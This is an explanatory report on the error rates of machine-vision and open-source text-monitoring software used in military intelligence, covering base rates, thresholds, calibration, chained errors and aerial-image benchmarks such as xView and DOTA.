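# The reliability of machine vision and open-source monitoring in military intelligence analysis

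## What the systems do and how their errors are measured

Military intelligence services collect more images and foreign-language text than their staff can review, so they use software for much of the initial review. Machine vision marks aircraft, vehicles and buildings in satellite and drone images. Language software translates, sorts and summarises news, social media posts and propaganda, which analysts call open-source monitoring because the material is public. Both are forms of decision support, software that finds, sorts or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Decision support predates the present wave of AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates it to the 1970s, when it relied on intricate decision trees. Developers now train the software on examples instead. Nobody writes down the rule by which it identifies a tank, so evaluators have to count its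 mistakes to learn how often it is wrong.

The main system in the United States is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines satellite intelligence, readiness reports from friendly units and social media posts in one display, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users above 100,000 in September 2026. NATO acquired a version in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). The Israeli army uses Lavender, a database that scores people by how likely they are to pose a threat, and Gospel, which locates and evaluates buildings and other structures as targets. Wood and colleagues note that most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence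 analysts. They also report that Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, has offered its service to Ukraine, though exactly how it is used remains unclear.

### From a satellite image to a database entry

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which turns imagery into intelligence for the US government and its forces, receives requests for images and decides which satellites to point where. Its capabilities guide (NGA, 2025) lists the sensors it can use, including radar, which works at night and in almost any weather. The choice of sensor affects which detectors will work later, because a detector trained on photographs is of little use on radar images, which look very different.

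Suppose a satellite takes an ordinary photograph of an airfield. The image is too large for most detectors to process at once, and shrinking it would erase the small objects the analyst is looking for. At half a metre per pixel, an eight-metre truck is only sixteen pixels long. The software therefore cuts the image into tiles. *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method in which the tiles overlap, so an aircraft on the edge of one tile has a good chance of appearing whole in the next.

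The object detector processes each tile separately. It draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score, usually a number between 0 and 1. The label can be coarse (airplane, ship) or fine (a C-130 cargo plane). *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020), which describes a Lockheed Martin system for searching wide areas and watching known sites, treats coarse and fine labeling as the same problem.

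The software then reassembles the tiles. Because the tiles overlap, one aircraft may have two boxes. The program divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and if the result exceeds a set value, it treats them as one object. It also discards boxes that score below a threshold. Each of these settings can cause errors on its own. The program can count trucks parked close together as one, and small tiles can cut a large object into pieces that the detector doesn't recognise.

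The remaining detections go to an analyst. A civilian project gives an idea of the pace. In *Where are the Whales* (2025), software searched a satellite scene of 1,056 square kilometres and flagged 220 points, and three experts labelled all of them in a total of 31 minutes, or at most eight or nine seconds a look on average. Each expert saw a cut-out 100 metres square, chose one of sixteen classes (such as whale, ship, debris or oil) and got the next cut-out at once. Commercial tools have a similar step. The manual of Planet, a satellite imagery company, describes a filter for hiding low-scoring boxes and a review mode for cycling through the rest "to quickly remove false positives".

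A reviewer who checks only the locations that the software flags can correct false alarms but will not find the aircraft that the software missed.

The last step is to record what the object was, where it was and when. NGA calls this structured observation management, and in Trajectory Magazine's undated article *NGA Seeks to Achieve Object Contextualization*, an NGA staff member says that most of it was still manual. The records can also help train detectors, which learn from labels, or images in which a person has marked and named the objects. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving the conversion of structured observations into labels among the agency's objectives. A detection error that an analyst misses could therefore end up in the next model's training data.

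NGA distributes some products labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said no human hands are involved in them. The label distinguishes products in which software interpreted the image from those in which it only handled distribution. Readers can use it to see whether a person has examined the image, but it doesn't give an error rate.

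### From a foreign-language post to a summary

Text goes through more steps, most of them carried out by software. Suppose a resident of a Russian border town posts two lines about army trucks heading for the bridge. Monitoring software collects posts by keyword, account or place. If it is searching by keyword and the resident uses a slang word for the trucks that isn't on the list, the software won't collect the post, and nobody later in the process can notice that it is missing.

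If the system collects the post, a program identifies its language to choose the right translation model. This is difficult because the post is only two lines long and people near borders mix languages. The model then translates the post into English. A classifier attaches labels, which may give a topic, such as troop movements, or a sentiment, such as hostility to the government. Each label has a score and a threshold, much like the detector's boxes. Finally, a language model summarizes this post and several hundred others in one paragraph.

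NGA has tools for parts of this. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) spoke of automated sifting, sorting and translating of "billions of words", and said that the agency's Maritime Safety Office categorises 1,100 automated messages a day, with 35 per cent fewer data entry errors. Without the number of errors before the change, the percentage shows that errors fell but not how many remain.

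Software can process intercepted speech in the same way. The company Primer says its system filters out music and non-Russian audio, translates the rest into English and reduces it to bullet points. Wood and colleagues worry that if such a system has learned little of a region's speech, it may flag expressions that are harmless there as suspicious. An analyst would find this mistake hard to catch. The analyst can check a box drawn on an image of an airfield by looking at the image, but checking a summary means going back to the original recording or post, in a language the analyst may not know.

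### Counting the errors

To count errors, testers need cases where someone already knows the right answer. Suppose they take 1,000 image tiles, 50 of which show a missile launcher, and run a detector over them with these results:

| | Launcher in the tile | No launcher in the tile |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 20 |
| No alarm | 10 | 930 |

Recall is the share of real objects that the system finds, here 40 of 50, or 80 per cent. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, here 40 of 60, or 67 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 20 of 950, or about 2 per cent. People easily confuse precision with the false-positive rate, and a vendor may have reasons to quote whichever looks better. In this table, one alarm in three is wrong even though the false-positive rate is only about 2 per cent. The same measures apply to text, with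 relevant posts in place of launchers.

The table counts tiles because each tile either contains a launcher or does not. A detector that draws boxes could put a wrong box almost anywhere, so there is no natural way to count the places it correctly left empty, and the false-positive rate has no firm denominator. Tests of object detection therefore mostly report precision and recall, or the number of false alarms per square kilometre.

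Each of these figures holds only at a particular threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. If the testers lower it, the detector might find 46 of the 50 launchers but raise 110 false alarms, which would increase recall to 92 per cent and reduce precision to 29 per cent. Engineers make this trade-off deliberately. *Group Evidence Matters* (2025) sets a threshold of 0.30 for detections on the whole image and only 0.15 for detections on tiles to catch more true objects, then uses further checks to filter out the extra false ones. Because a system that flags everything has perfect recall, a recall figure is almost useless without the precision at the same threshold.

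Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is the figure most people ask for, but it is misleading when few tiles contain launchers. The detector in the table is right on about 970 of 1,000 tiles, or 97 per cent. A program that never raised an alarm would score 95 per cent and find no launchers. The version of the detector with the lower threshold scores 88.6 per cent, less than that program, though an air-defence planner might well prefer it because it misses only four launchers.

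This happens because the 950 empty tiles outnumber the 50 that matter. In real searches the imbalance is far greater. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020) warns that detectors with accuracy of around 99 per cent on benchmark images still generate a "tremendous number of errors" over areas larger than 1,000 square kilometres. The number of errors depends on the base rate, which is how common the target is among everything the system examines.

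### Confidence, unfamiliar objects and the military user

A detector's confidence score often cannot be read as the probability that it is right. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is correct. If a well-calibrated detector gives 100 boxes a score of 0.8, about 80 of them are correct. A badly calibrated detector can rank its boxes in a sensible order and still be right only half the time when it gives a score of 0.8. This matters little if an analyst uses the score only to decide what to look at first, but an analyst who reads it as the chance that a truck is military may be seriously wrong.

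Calibration can also hold in testing but fail in the field because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. Snow, a new camouflage net, or an enemy who has learned about the detector and adapted to it can cause such a shift. The usual remedy is to collect new images and have people label them, which is slow. Whitworth described an NGA tool that lets soldiers in the field train a new model in hours or days instead of the months it used to take. Training a model that quickly leaves little time to test it.

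*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart et al., 2025), a white paper from the sensor maker HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, defines a system as reliable if, within a defined use, it has a high probability of detecting objects and an adequate false-alarm rate, and if it flags weak or ambiguous results to the user. The paper adds that bias in the training data makes a system less reliable. The definition leaves "adequate" vague, because an acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what a false alarm would lead to.

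In their worked example, a submarine officer scans the surface through a periscope camera. The software labels two vessels as civilian and cannot classify a third. To show that the scenario is technically realistic, they ran a picture of a whaling boat through a classifier trained on the twenty best-represented classes in a database of fighting ships. The top score was 28 per cent for "training ship", which they count as rather civilian, followed by 20 per cent for "patrol boat", which is military. In the scenario, the screen shows a warning and the consequences of a mistake in either direction. A heat map shows that the harpoon on the bow raised the military score. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaler and dives to avoid a collision.

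The example shows well how a warning should work, but it is an easy case. Anneken and colleagues chose the image for the purpose, and the classifier, which had probably not been trained on whalers, happened to split its confidence among several wrong answers. Classifiers also give unfamiliar objects high scores under the wrong label. If the harpoon had led the classifier to give "patrol boat" a score of 90 per cent, no warning about ambiguity would have appeared, and the officer would have had less reason to zoom in.

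### Four levels of use

The same incorrect bounding box can waste a few seconds or lead to a family's death, depending on who acts on it. It helps to distinguish four levels of use: sorting data, reporting to a commander, nominating targets and approving a strike.

When software only sorts data for analysts, false alarms do little harm. *SaRNet* (2021) grew out of a search-and-rescue operation in which volunteers marked possible targets in satellite tiles and other volunteers then checked the marks against older imagery. The searchers could tolerate many false positives at the first step because the second would filter them out. A missed target is more serious because the checkers never see the tile. A low detection threshold therefore makes sense for this kind of sorting, and much military use is close to it. In *high fidelity insight from medium resolution imagery*, published by the mapping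 company Esri, an analyst at US Southern Command says that the imagery intelligence produced there served "monitoring rather than combat purposes".

A report to a commander leaves out much of the uncertainty in a finding. Six detections with confidence scores between 0.3 and 0.9 become "six launchers". A false report can send aircraft or troops to the wrong place or raise an alert when no attack is coming, and a miss can leave a force without warning. There is usually still time to ask for another image. The machine-generated products that NGA circulates are reports of this kind. Breaking Defense reports that Whitworth told a conference it was important for commanders to know the origin of these products so that they could ask further questions.

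Target nomination means proposing an object or place for attack, before approval. Maven can automatically identify potential targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). A false alarm at this level puts a civilian building, or in Lavender's case a person, on a target list. A miss leaves an enemy weapon in action, so there is pressure to lower the threshold here too. Wood and colleagues note that a system for processing intelligence and one for nominating targets may make exactly the same mistakes equally often, and that only the significance of the output differs. Detections are also used beyond the level they were made for. NGA feeds Maven's detections into several other platforms, where they can still reflect a setting chosen for a first sift of the imagery.

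Governments and vendors reserve strike approval for people. Newsmax reports that Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Israel claims that a human operator must always approve a lethal or destructive action. By these accounts, the software only supports decisions, right up to the attack. Wood and colleagues are concerned that the way a system presents a recommendation can make people more likely to accept it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The approver may have only the box, the label and a summary to go on, and an error that gets past approval can kill the wrong people or leave the intended threat in place.

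## How errors behave when targets are rare and steps are chained

Someone who approves a strike based on a detection needs to know how likely the detection is to be right. That depends on how good the detector is, how rare the target is, and what other people and programs did with the detection before it reached the approver. A worked example with missile launchers shows how these factors combine. Its figures and the other hypothetical cases that follow are invented for illustration. Figures for real searches come with the names of the studies that measured them.

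### One hundred launchers in 100,000 tiles

Suppose an image of a large region is split into 100,000 tiles, 100 of which contain a launcher. A detector with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent finds 90 launchers and misses 10. It also raises false alarms on 999 of the 99,900 empty tiles. Of the 1,089 alarms that reach the analyst, about 8 per cent are correct.

This is a good result for sorting. An analyst working at the pace of the experts in the whale search, eight or nine seconds a tile, would need about six working weeks to look at the whole region and about two and a half hours for the alarms. Checking only the alarms would miss ten launchers. The same output would be useless as a list of targets, because eleven of every twelve entries are empty ground.

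How much a reviewer improves the list depends on how many false alarms the reviewer rejects. Suppose two reviewers each keep 95 per cent of the true alarms, but one rejects 90 per cent of the false ones and the other, who is hastier, rejects only half.

| | Launchers on the list | Empty tiles on the list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| After the careful reviewer | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |
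| After the hasty reviewer | about 86 | about 500 | 15% |

Even the careful reviewer passes on a list in which most entries are wrong. Better recall would hardly help. If the detector found all 100 launchers, its precision would rise from 8 to 9 per cent, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 47 per cent. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He assumed a site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. With one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, 66 per cent of alarms would be genuine if the detector caught every intrusion record, and 58 per cent if it caught only 70 per cent of them.

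Precision also depends on how common launchers are in the area searched. If one tile in 100 held a launcher, as might happen around a large base, the same detector would have a precision of 48 per cent. At one in 10,000, its precision would be below 1 per cent. A precision figure quoted by a vendor is therefore of very little use for predicting results in the buyer's next search unless the vendor also gives the base rate.

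### Two searches for real missile sites

Two studies from the University of Missouri allow a comparison with real imagery. Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, searched about 88,600 square kilometres of south-eastern China, an area with 16 such sites. Their software cut the imagery into 19.7 million overlapping pieces and raised an alarm on about 9,300. A second program grouped neighbouring alarms into about 2,100 candidate locations. These included 15 of the 16 sites, so the list's precision was about 0.7 per cent, far worse than in the invented example.

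In the human review, four novices nevertheless rejected more than 99.9 per cent of false alarms, compared with 90 per cent for the careful reviewer in the invented example. They went through the candidates in 42 minutes on average, and none of them accepted more than one false site. Three students with several hundred hours of experience had needed about 60 hours each to search the region by eye, with nearly the same overall accuracy.

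The type of target explains much of this. A missile site like those in the study is 200 to 250 metres across and typically has four to six launch pads in a ring around a control position. A person can recognise that pattern, or its absence, in a second or two. A single truck under a net would be much harder to recognise, so the rejection rate may not be the same. Novices also differed in how many sites they missed. Two found 15 of the 16, while one found only 11.

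Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, repeated the search with a newer detector. In testing it scored 99.4 per cent on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Over the Chinese study area it found all 16 missile sites but also produced 338 false candidates, a precision of 4.5 per cent. Precision fell because missile sites are much rarer in southern China than in the test set, which contained one for every four empty images. By the study's calculation, a detector with 99 per cent accuracy that examines small overlapping windows would make 88,000 errors in 10,000 square kilometres.

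Test figures can also overstate the number of false alarms. The detector that Marcum and colleagues used had a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent in testing at the threshold they chose. Over 19.7 million pieces, that would have meant about 315,000 false alarms, more than thirty times the number they got. They had taken the empty test images from points five kilometres from known missile sites, to match the land cover there, and much of the region was probably easier to tell apart from a missile site. The rate also varied within the region. One block of 11,041 square kilometres produced 453 alarms, while a smaller block produced 2,332, although it contained only one site. The invented example assumes the same false-positive rate for every tile, but the rate varies across any real landscape. The calculation can therefore show why a list will be full of false alarms, but it cannot predict how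 many there will be.

### Where to set the threshold

If missing a launcher is much worse than wasting a few seconds on an empty tile, the system should raise an alarm even when a launcher is unlikely. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the exact point from the costs of the two mistakes. Call the probability of a launcher p, the cost of a false alarm C_FP and the cost of a miss C_FN, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the tile is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Ignoring the tile is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

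(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

and rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05. If a false alarm is 20 times as harmful as a miss, it is 20/21, or about 0.95. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud would cost so much.

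Sorting resembles the first case, while target nomination can resemble the second, at least where a false alarm may kill a family and someone will probably get another chance to find a missed launcher. If an office nominates targets but keeps the sorting threshold of 0.05, a tile with a 10 per cent probability of holding a launcher goes on the target list. With the losses reversed, listing the tile has an expected loss of 18 units, compared with 0.1 for leaving it off.

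The same sum for all 100,000 tiles shows how one detector can suit the first job and fail at the second. With sorting costs, the detector's total is 1,199 units, made up of 999 for false alarms and 200 for the ten misses. Having no detector would mean missing every launcher, for a total of 2,000, so the detector is worth using. With nomination costs, the total is 19,990 units if the alarms go unreviewed and 100 if nothing is nominated. Careful review reduces the total to about 2,010, but that is still twenty times the total for nominating nothing, because the reviewed list's precision is only 46 per cent, far below the threshold of 95 per cent.

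Cannaday and colleagues added detectors for launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles to remove false candidates. One combination of detectors kept all 16 sites and left 39 false alarms, a precision of 29 per cent. Another left only 11 false alarms, a precision of 58 per cent, but lost a site. The second combination is better unless a miss is more than 28 times as bad as a false alarm, since it removes 28 false alarms and adds one miss. Cannaday and colleagues note that people searching for very rare objects often want to keep every site. Both results probably overstate the method's performance, because the team compared more than 200 combinations on the same 16 sites and reported the best.

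Whoever uses the formula has to set the costs, which is the hardest part. No test can measure how many missed launchers are as bad as one dead family, and some people will reject the comparison altogether. The costs also vary from target to target. A false alarm in open desert does less harm than one beside a hospital, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that when costs vary in this way, each item needs its own threshold. A single threshold for a whole theatre of war can't reflect these differences. The formula also allows only two answers, while an analyst can often ask for another image. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticises traditional cost-based methods for offering no option to abstain when the prediction is too uncertain.

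### Why the threshold needs calibrated probabilities

The threshold applies to probabilities, so it fails with badly calibrated scores. Elkan points out that some methods push nearly all their scores towards 0 or 1. An office that requires a score of 0.95 from such a detector may wrongly believe that its standard is strict.

A well-calibrated score becomes inaccurate when the base rate changes. Suppose engineers calibrate a detector on a test set in which half of the tiles contain a launcher. Of every 100 test tiles with a score of 0.95, 95 contain one, which is odds of 19 to 1. In the region of 100,000 tiles, the odds that a tile contains a launcher before scoring are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1. The odds for a tile with the same score are therefore 19 to 999, a probability of less than 2 per cent.

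Elkan proves the general rule. If b is the base rate in the test set and b′ the base rate in the field, the corrected probability p′ satisfies

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × [b′ / (1 − b′)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)].

The correction is easy to apply, but it assumes that launchers and empty tiles look the same in both places and that only their relative numbers differ. Distribution shift would break that assumption. The correction also requires an estimate of b′, which depends on how many launchers the region contains, and that is part of what the search is meant to find out.

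Engineers can also find the threshold by trial, without the formula. They run the detector on a separate set of labelled images, add up its mistakes at each possible threshold, weighted by seriousness, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. This works without calibrated scores, but the labelled images have to resemble the real search, including in how rare the target is. With 16 known sites, a single miss changes the measured recall by about six percentage points, so a fine choice between thresholds would depend on chance.

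### Errors in a chain

Suppose the resident's post about army trucks passes through four steps: collection, translation, labelling and summary. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right in about 81 per cent of cases (0.95⁴). Nearly one report in five therefore contains an error, even though each step scores well when tested separately.

The figure of 81 per cent counts any error as fatal and assumes that no later step repairs an earlier one, though an analyst who knows the region might well notice an absurd translation. Whether the steps fail independently matters less than one might expect. If all four failed on the same difficult posts, 95 per cent of reports would be intact, and if no two failed on the same post, 80 per cent would.

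Marcum and colleagues describe a real error of this kind. Their detector flagged one missile site with a confidence of 99.999 per cent, so tests of the detector alone would have counted the site as a success. The grouping program then discarded it because it treated isolated alarms as strays, a sensible rule for reducing false alarms. All six people who reviewed the software's candidates, including two experts, missed the site because it was not among them. The three students who searched the same imagery by eye all found it.

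Overlapping errors do much more damage when people use one check to confirm another. The careful reviewer's list contained 86 launchers and 100 empty tiles. If a second reviewer of equal skill checks it and makes mistakes independently, about 81 launchers and 10 empty tiles remain, a precision of 89 per cent. A third such reviewer would raise precision to nearly 99 per cent, but the list would then be missing 23 of the 100 launchers.

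But the 100 empty tiles on that list have already fooled one careful reviewer, perhaps because a fuel lorry looks like a launcher from above, and the second reviewer sees the same picture. If the second reviewer rejects only 20 per cent of these tiles, precision rises to just 50 per cent. Requiring three signatures can therefore offer little more protection than requiring one, unless the later reviewers have different evidence.

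A second report adds less evidence if it depends on the first. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a launcher near a bridge, and a source is ten times as likely to report a launcher when one is there as when none is. One report raises the probability to 53 per cent. A second, independent report raises it to 92 per cent. If the second report is a news item based only on the first, the probability stays at 53 per cent.

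This mistake is easy to make with software that merges many feeds. MetaConstellation, a Palantir product that Wood and colleagues describe, combines satellite, radar and acoustic data with ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and according to Palantir it can alert users when a rule they have set is met. A rule that requires two reports of a launcher gives little protection if both can come from one post. Indicators within a single score can also overlap. Wood and colleagues list phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address among the inputs to Lavender's risk scores. A family that has lost its home to bombing may both move often and make unusual calls, and a score that treated these as independent signs would count the same innocent reason twice.

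### Four routes from routine work to decisions about force

An error, setting or habit from low-stakes work can reach a decision about force by four routes, and each needs a different remedy.

The simplest case is an inherited threshold. Marcum and colleagues chose theirs partly because a lower one would have produced too many false alarms for a practical search. That makes sense for saving reviewers' time, but it doesn't account for the harm of bombing the wrong place. Users on another platform can set a stricter threshold only if the detections arrive with their scores. If they receive just the boxes and labels, they may not know that anyone chose a threshold.

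A stored label can mislead even when the original detection was right. A record that now reads only "missile site" may once have carried a date and a score of 0.6. Marcum and colleagues explain that a single image often cannot show whether a site is active, inactive or long abandoned, because crews move or hide the launch vehicles. They therefore counted any place with a recognisable pattern of launch areas and related features as a site. A targeting officer who took the label to mean that missiles were there now would be inferring more than it supports. Labels also go out of date. If 2 per cent of correctly labelled sites changed use each year, about 18 per cent of the labels would be wrong after ten years, even if the detector had made no mistakes. The age of target records is also an issue in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

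Errors can also return to the system as inputs. Marcum and colleagues propose feeding both correct and false detections back into the detector to teach it the difference. This is useful if people have sorted the two correctly. If engineers used the careful reviewer's list of 186 tiles as examples of launchers, more than half would show no launcher. Reusing detections can also create false confirmation. An analyst who checks a new detection against the database may find a matching record from last month that the same detector made from the same misleading shape. The analyst can discover this only if the record includes its origin.

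The last route is trust earned on easier tasks, and no software change will close it. A user who has watched a detector find missile sites 250 metres across has learned little about how it handles a truck sixteen pixels long. The opposite reaction is also possible. Axelsson expected frequent false alarms to teach security staff to ignore every alarm, though he had to rely on studies of power stations and factories. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly either habit affects people who review machine output.

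Experience is a particularly poor guide to how often a detector misses rare targets, because the misses are hard to notice. Suppose an analyst in the invented example checks by eye 1,000 of the tiles that the detector did not flag. There is about a 90 per cent chance that none of them contains a launcher, even though the detector misses one launcher in ten.

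## Public tests of image recognition from above

Outsiders cannot test the detectors that armed forces use. Researchers have instead published benchmarks, which are large collections of labelled satellite and aerial images, and anyone with a detector can compare its output with the labels. Benchmark scores do not show the error rate of a military system, because an army may have better training images and a detector built for a single kind of target. The scores do give a fair idea of which objects are easy or hard to find from above.

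### How a detector earns its score

*xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes a benchmark that a Pentagon innovation unit built with NGA and the satellite company DigitalGlobe. The benchmark contains over a million objects in 60 classes, from small cars to oil tankers, in images covering more than 1,400 square kilometres at 0.3 metres per pixel. Trained workers drew a box around each object and labelled it.

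A program scores a detector by comparing the detector's boxes with the workers' boxes. It divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover. This fraction, called intersection over union, is also used to merge duplicate boxes. A detection usually counts as correct if its label is right and the fraction is at least 0.5. Otherwise, the program records a false alarm, and also a miss if no other box fits the object.

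This rule penalises position errors more heavily when the object is small. Suppose a detector draws a box of exactly the right size, but two pixels too low and two pixels too far to the right. The fraction is 0.92 for an object 100 pixels square, so the box passes, but only 0.47 for an object 10 pixels square, so the box fails. Two pixels in an xView image are 60 centimetres on the ground, which wouldn't matter to an analyst looking for a car. Some of the poor scores for small objects therefore come from the scoring rule.

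The next step turns the correct and incorrect boxes into a single number. Suppose the test images contain four trucks and the detector draws five boxes. The program goes through them from the most to the least confident:

| Box | Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 100% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.8 | yes | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.7 | no | 67% | 50% |
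| 4 | 0.6 | yes | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | no | 60% | 75% |

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Here the detector finds the first two trucks at a precision of 100 per cent and the third at 75 per cent. It never finds the fourth, which counts as zero, so the average precision is 69 per cent. A benchmark with many classes averages this figure across the classes to give the mean average precision, or mAP.

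Ding, Xue and colleagues use this measure in *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2021) for DOTA, a benchmark of satellite and aerial images on which researchers still compete. The score depends on the formula used to compute the area. *PKINet-v2* (2026) presents a new detector and gives its mAP on the same ship images as 90.75 per cent by a formula from 2007 and 98.84 per cent by one from 2012.

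### Why the score is not a field error rate

The share of a detector's boxes that are right (its precision) and the share of trucks it finds both depend on the threshold, which the user has to choose. With a threshold of 0.75, the detector in the table has a precision of 100 per cent and finds half the trucks, and with a threshold of 0.55 both figures are 75 per cent. No threshold makes either figure equal to the detector's average precision of 69 per cent.

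Averaging scores across classes hides even more. The newest version of DOTA contains more than 1.2 million small vehicles and only 611 helipads, but each class counts for one eighteenth of the final score. A customer who cares only about helicopters or only about trucks has to look up the score for that class.

A bigger problem is that the test images show too little empty ground. Lam and colleagues took the coordinates of mines, ports and airfields from public databases, checked by hand that the imagery showed the objects they wanted, and cropped it to those areas. The first version of DOTA also consists mostly of areas full of objects, with an average of 67 per image. Ding and colleagues say that most earlier collections of aerial images contain too few examples of empty ground to represent the real world. In the invented search for launchers, false alarms on empty tiles made up most of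 the analyst's list, and a benchmark with little empty ground barely tests for them. Cannaday and colleagues' missile-site detector was nearly perfect on its test images, but most of its detections over southern China were false alarms.

Testers also treat the labels as correct, though some are wrong. To check the workers who labelled xView, experts labelled six square kilometres from each batch themselves. A batch passed if the workers had found 95 per cent of the experts' objects and if 75 per cent of the workers' boxes matched an expert's box. Up to a quarter of the boxes in a passing batch could therefore be wrong. Lam and colleagues admit that workers sometimes drew one box around a cluster of buildings, so a detector that correctly boxes each building separately loses points.

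xView divides its collection into training and test sets image by image, and each image is a square kilometre cut from a larger area. Two neighbouring squares of the same port can therefore end up in different sets. The detector is then tested on a place that its training images partly covered, with the same cranes and perhaps the same light. Its score would probably be lower in a country that was absent from the training images.

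### Scores from 2018 to 2026

The first published results on xView were poor. Lam and colleagues trained a standard detector of the time for seven days and reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 25.9 per cent. It did best on passenger and cargo planes, at 67 per cent. Pickup trucks and huts or tents scored below 1 per cent, although the dataset held more than a thousand examples of each. They note that the detector did best on large objects against uniform backgrounds, and that most of the planes were on runways. The score for planes therefore does not show how well the detector would find one under trees or in a village street.

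Newer detectors have improved on this, but their scores on xView are still low. Hurt, Bajkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained eleven detectors, published between 2015 and 2023, on each of three benchmarks. The highest F1 score that any of them reached was 81.7 per cent on RarePlanes, a set of aircraft images, 73.5 per cent on DOTA and 34.0 per cent on xView. Each detector was tested on the same benchmark it was trained on, so unfamiliar imagery does not explain the low score on xView. Objects in xView are often crowded or overlapping, and some classes have hundreds of thousands of examples while others have fewer than a thousand.

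A good result on one benchmark was a weak predictor of results on another. The detector FCOS came fifth of eleven on RarePlanes and last on DOTA. By a strict version of average precision, CO-DETR scored 64 per cent on a standard set of everyday photographs, 39 per cent on DOTA and 9 per cent on xView, so a vendor's score on ordinary photographs gives a military buyer almost no information.

The ranking also depends on what the user wants. On RarePlanes, CO-DETR had an average recall of 97.6 per cent with all its boxes counted, compared with 74.5 per cent for SWIN, the detector with the best F1. CO-DETR's F1 was eleven points lower than SWIN's. An office that only sorts images might well choose CO-DETR and accept the extra false alarms. Hurt and colleagues expected trouble with the four military classes in RarePlanes, which have few examples, but they report scores for all seven classes together,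 so readers cannot tell how well any of the detectors recognised military aircraft.

DOTA offers a longer record because its makers have made it harder twice. The first version, from 2018, has 2,806 images and 188,282 labelled objects. The second, from 2019, uses the same images but also includes labels for objects less than ten pixels across, which raised the total to 402,089. The third, from 2021, has 11,268 images and about 1.8 million objects. It adds many large images in which objects are sparse, some from a Chinese satellite and others from aircraft. Detectors have improved since then, and *LOGOS* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) reports the highest score on the third version. The table gives mAP in per cent.

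| Detector | First version | Tiny objects added | More sources, sparser images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best detector tested by Ding and colleagues | 73.8 | 65.0 | 52.8 |
| *PKINet-v2* | 80.5 | 73.6 | not reported |
| Nguyen and Tran | 81.3 | 70.0 | 66.0 |

The second column is the most useful for a military reader because only the labels changed. In *PKINet-v2*, the score for small vehicles fell from 81.2 to 52.7 per cent between the first and second versions of the test, while the score for large vehicles fell by less than four points. The number of labelled small vehicles had risen from about 49,000 to 242,000. About four in five small vehicles had therefore been unlabelled in the first version, and a detector was not penalised for missing them. This made the score of 81 per cent a badly misleading guide to the share of small vehicles that the software finds.

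The 66.0 per cent in the last row should be discounted heavily. For each image, Nguyen and Tran tell the detector which classes of object are present, and the software blocks all other labels, so it cannot report a helipad in an image that has none. An analyst searching for helipads doesn't know in advance which images contain them, and needs to know how often the detector raises false alarms in the others. Nguyen and Tran also describe their measure as an average over overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95, which is stricter than the measure behind their rivals' scores, so the 66.0 per cent can't safely be used to rank their detector above or below the others. The best score in their table from a detector that wasn't told which classes were present is 57.7 per cent.

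Even with the hint, their detector scored 13 per cent on helipads, and none of the others in the comparison exceeded 16 per cent. Helipads are not especially small, but they are the rarest class in the third version of DOTA, so a detector has few examples to learn from. Many military objects are similarly rare, and nobody has thousands of labelled images of a launcher that entered service last year.

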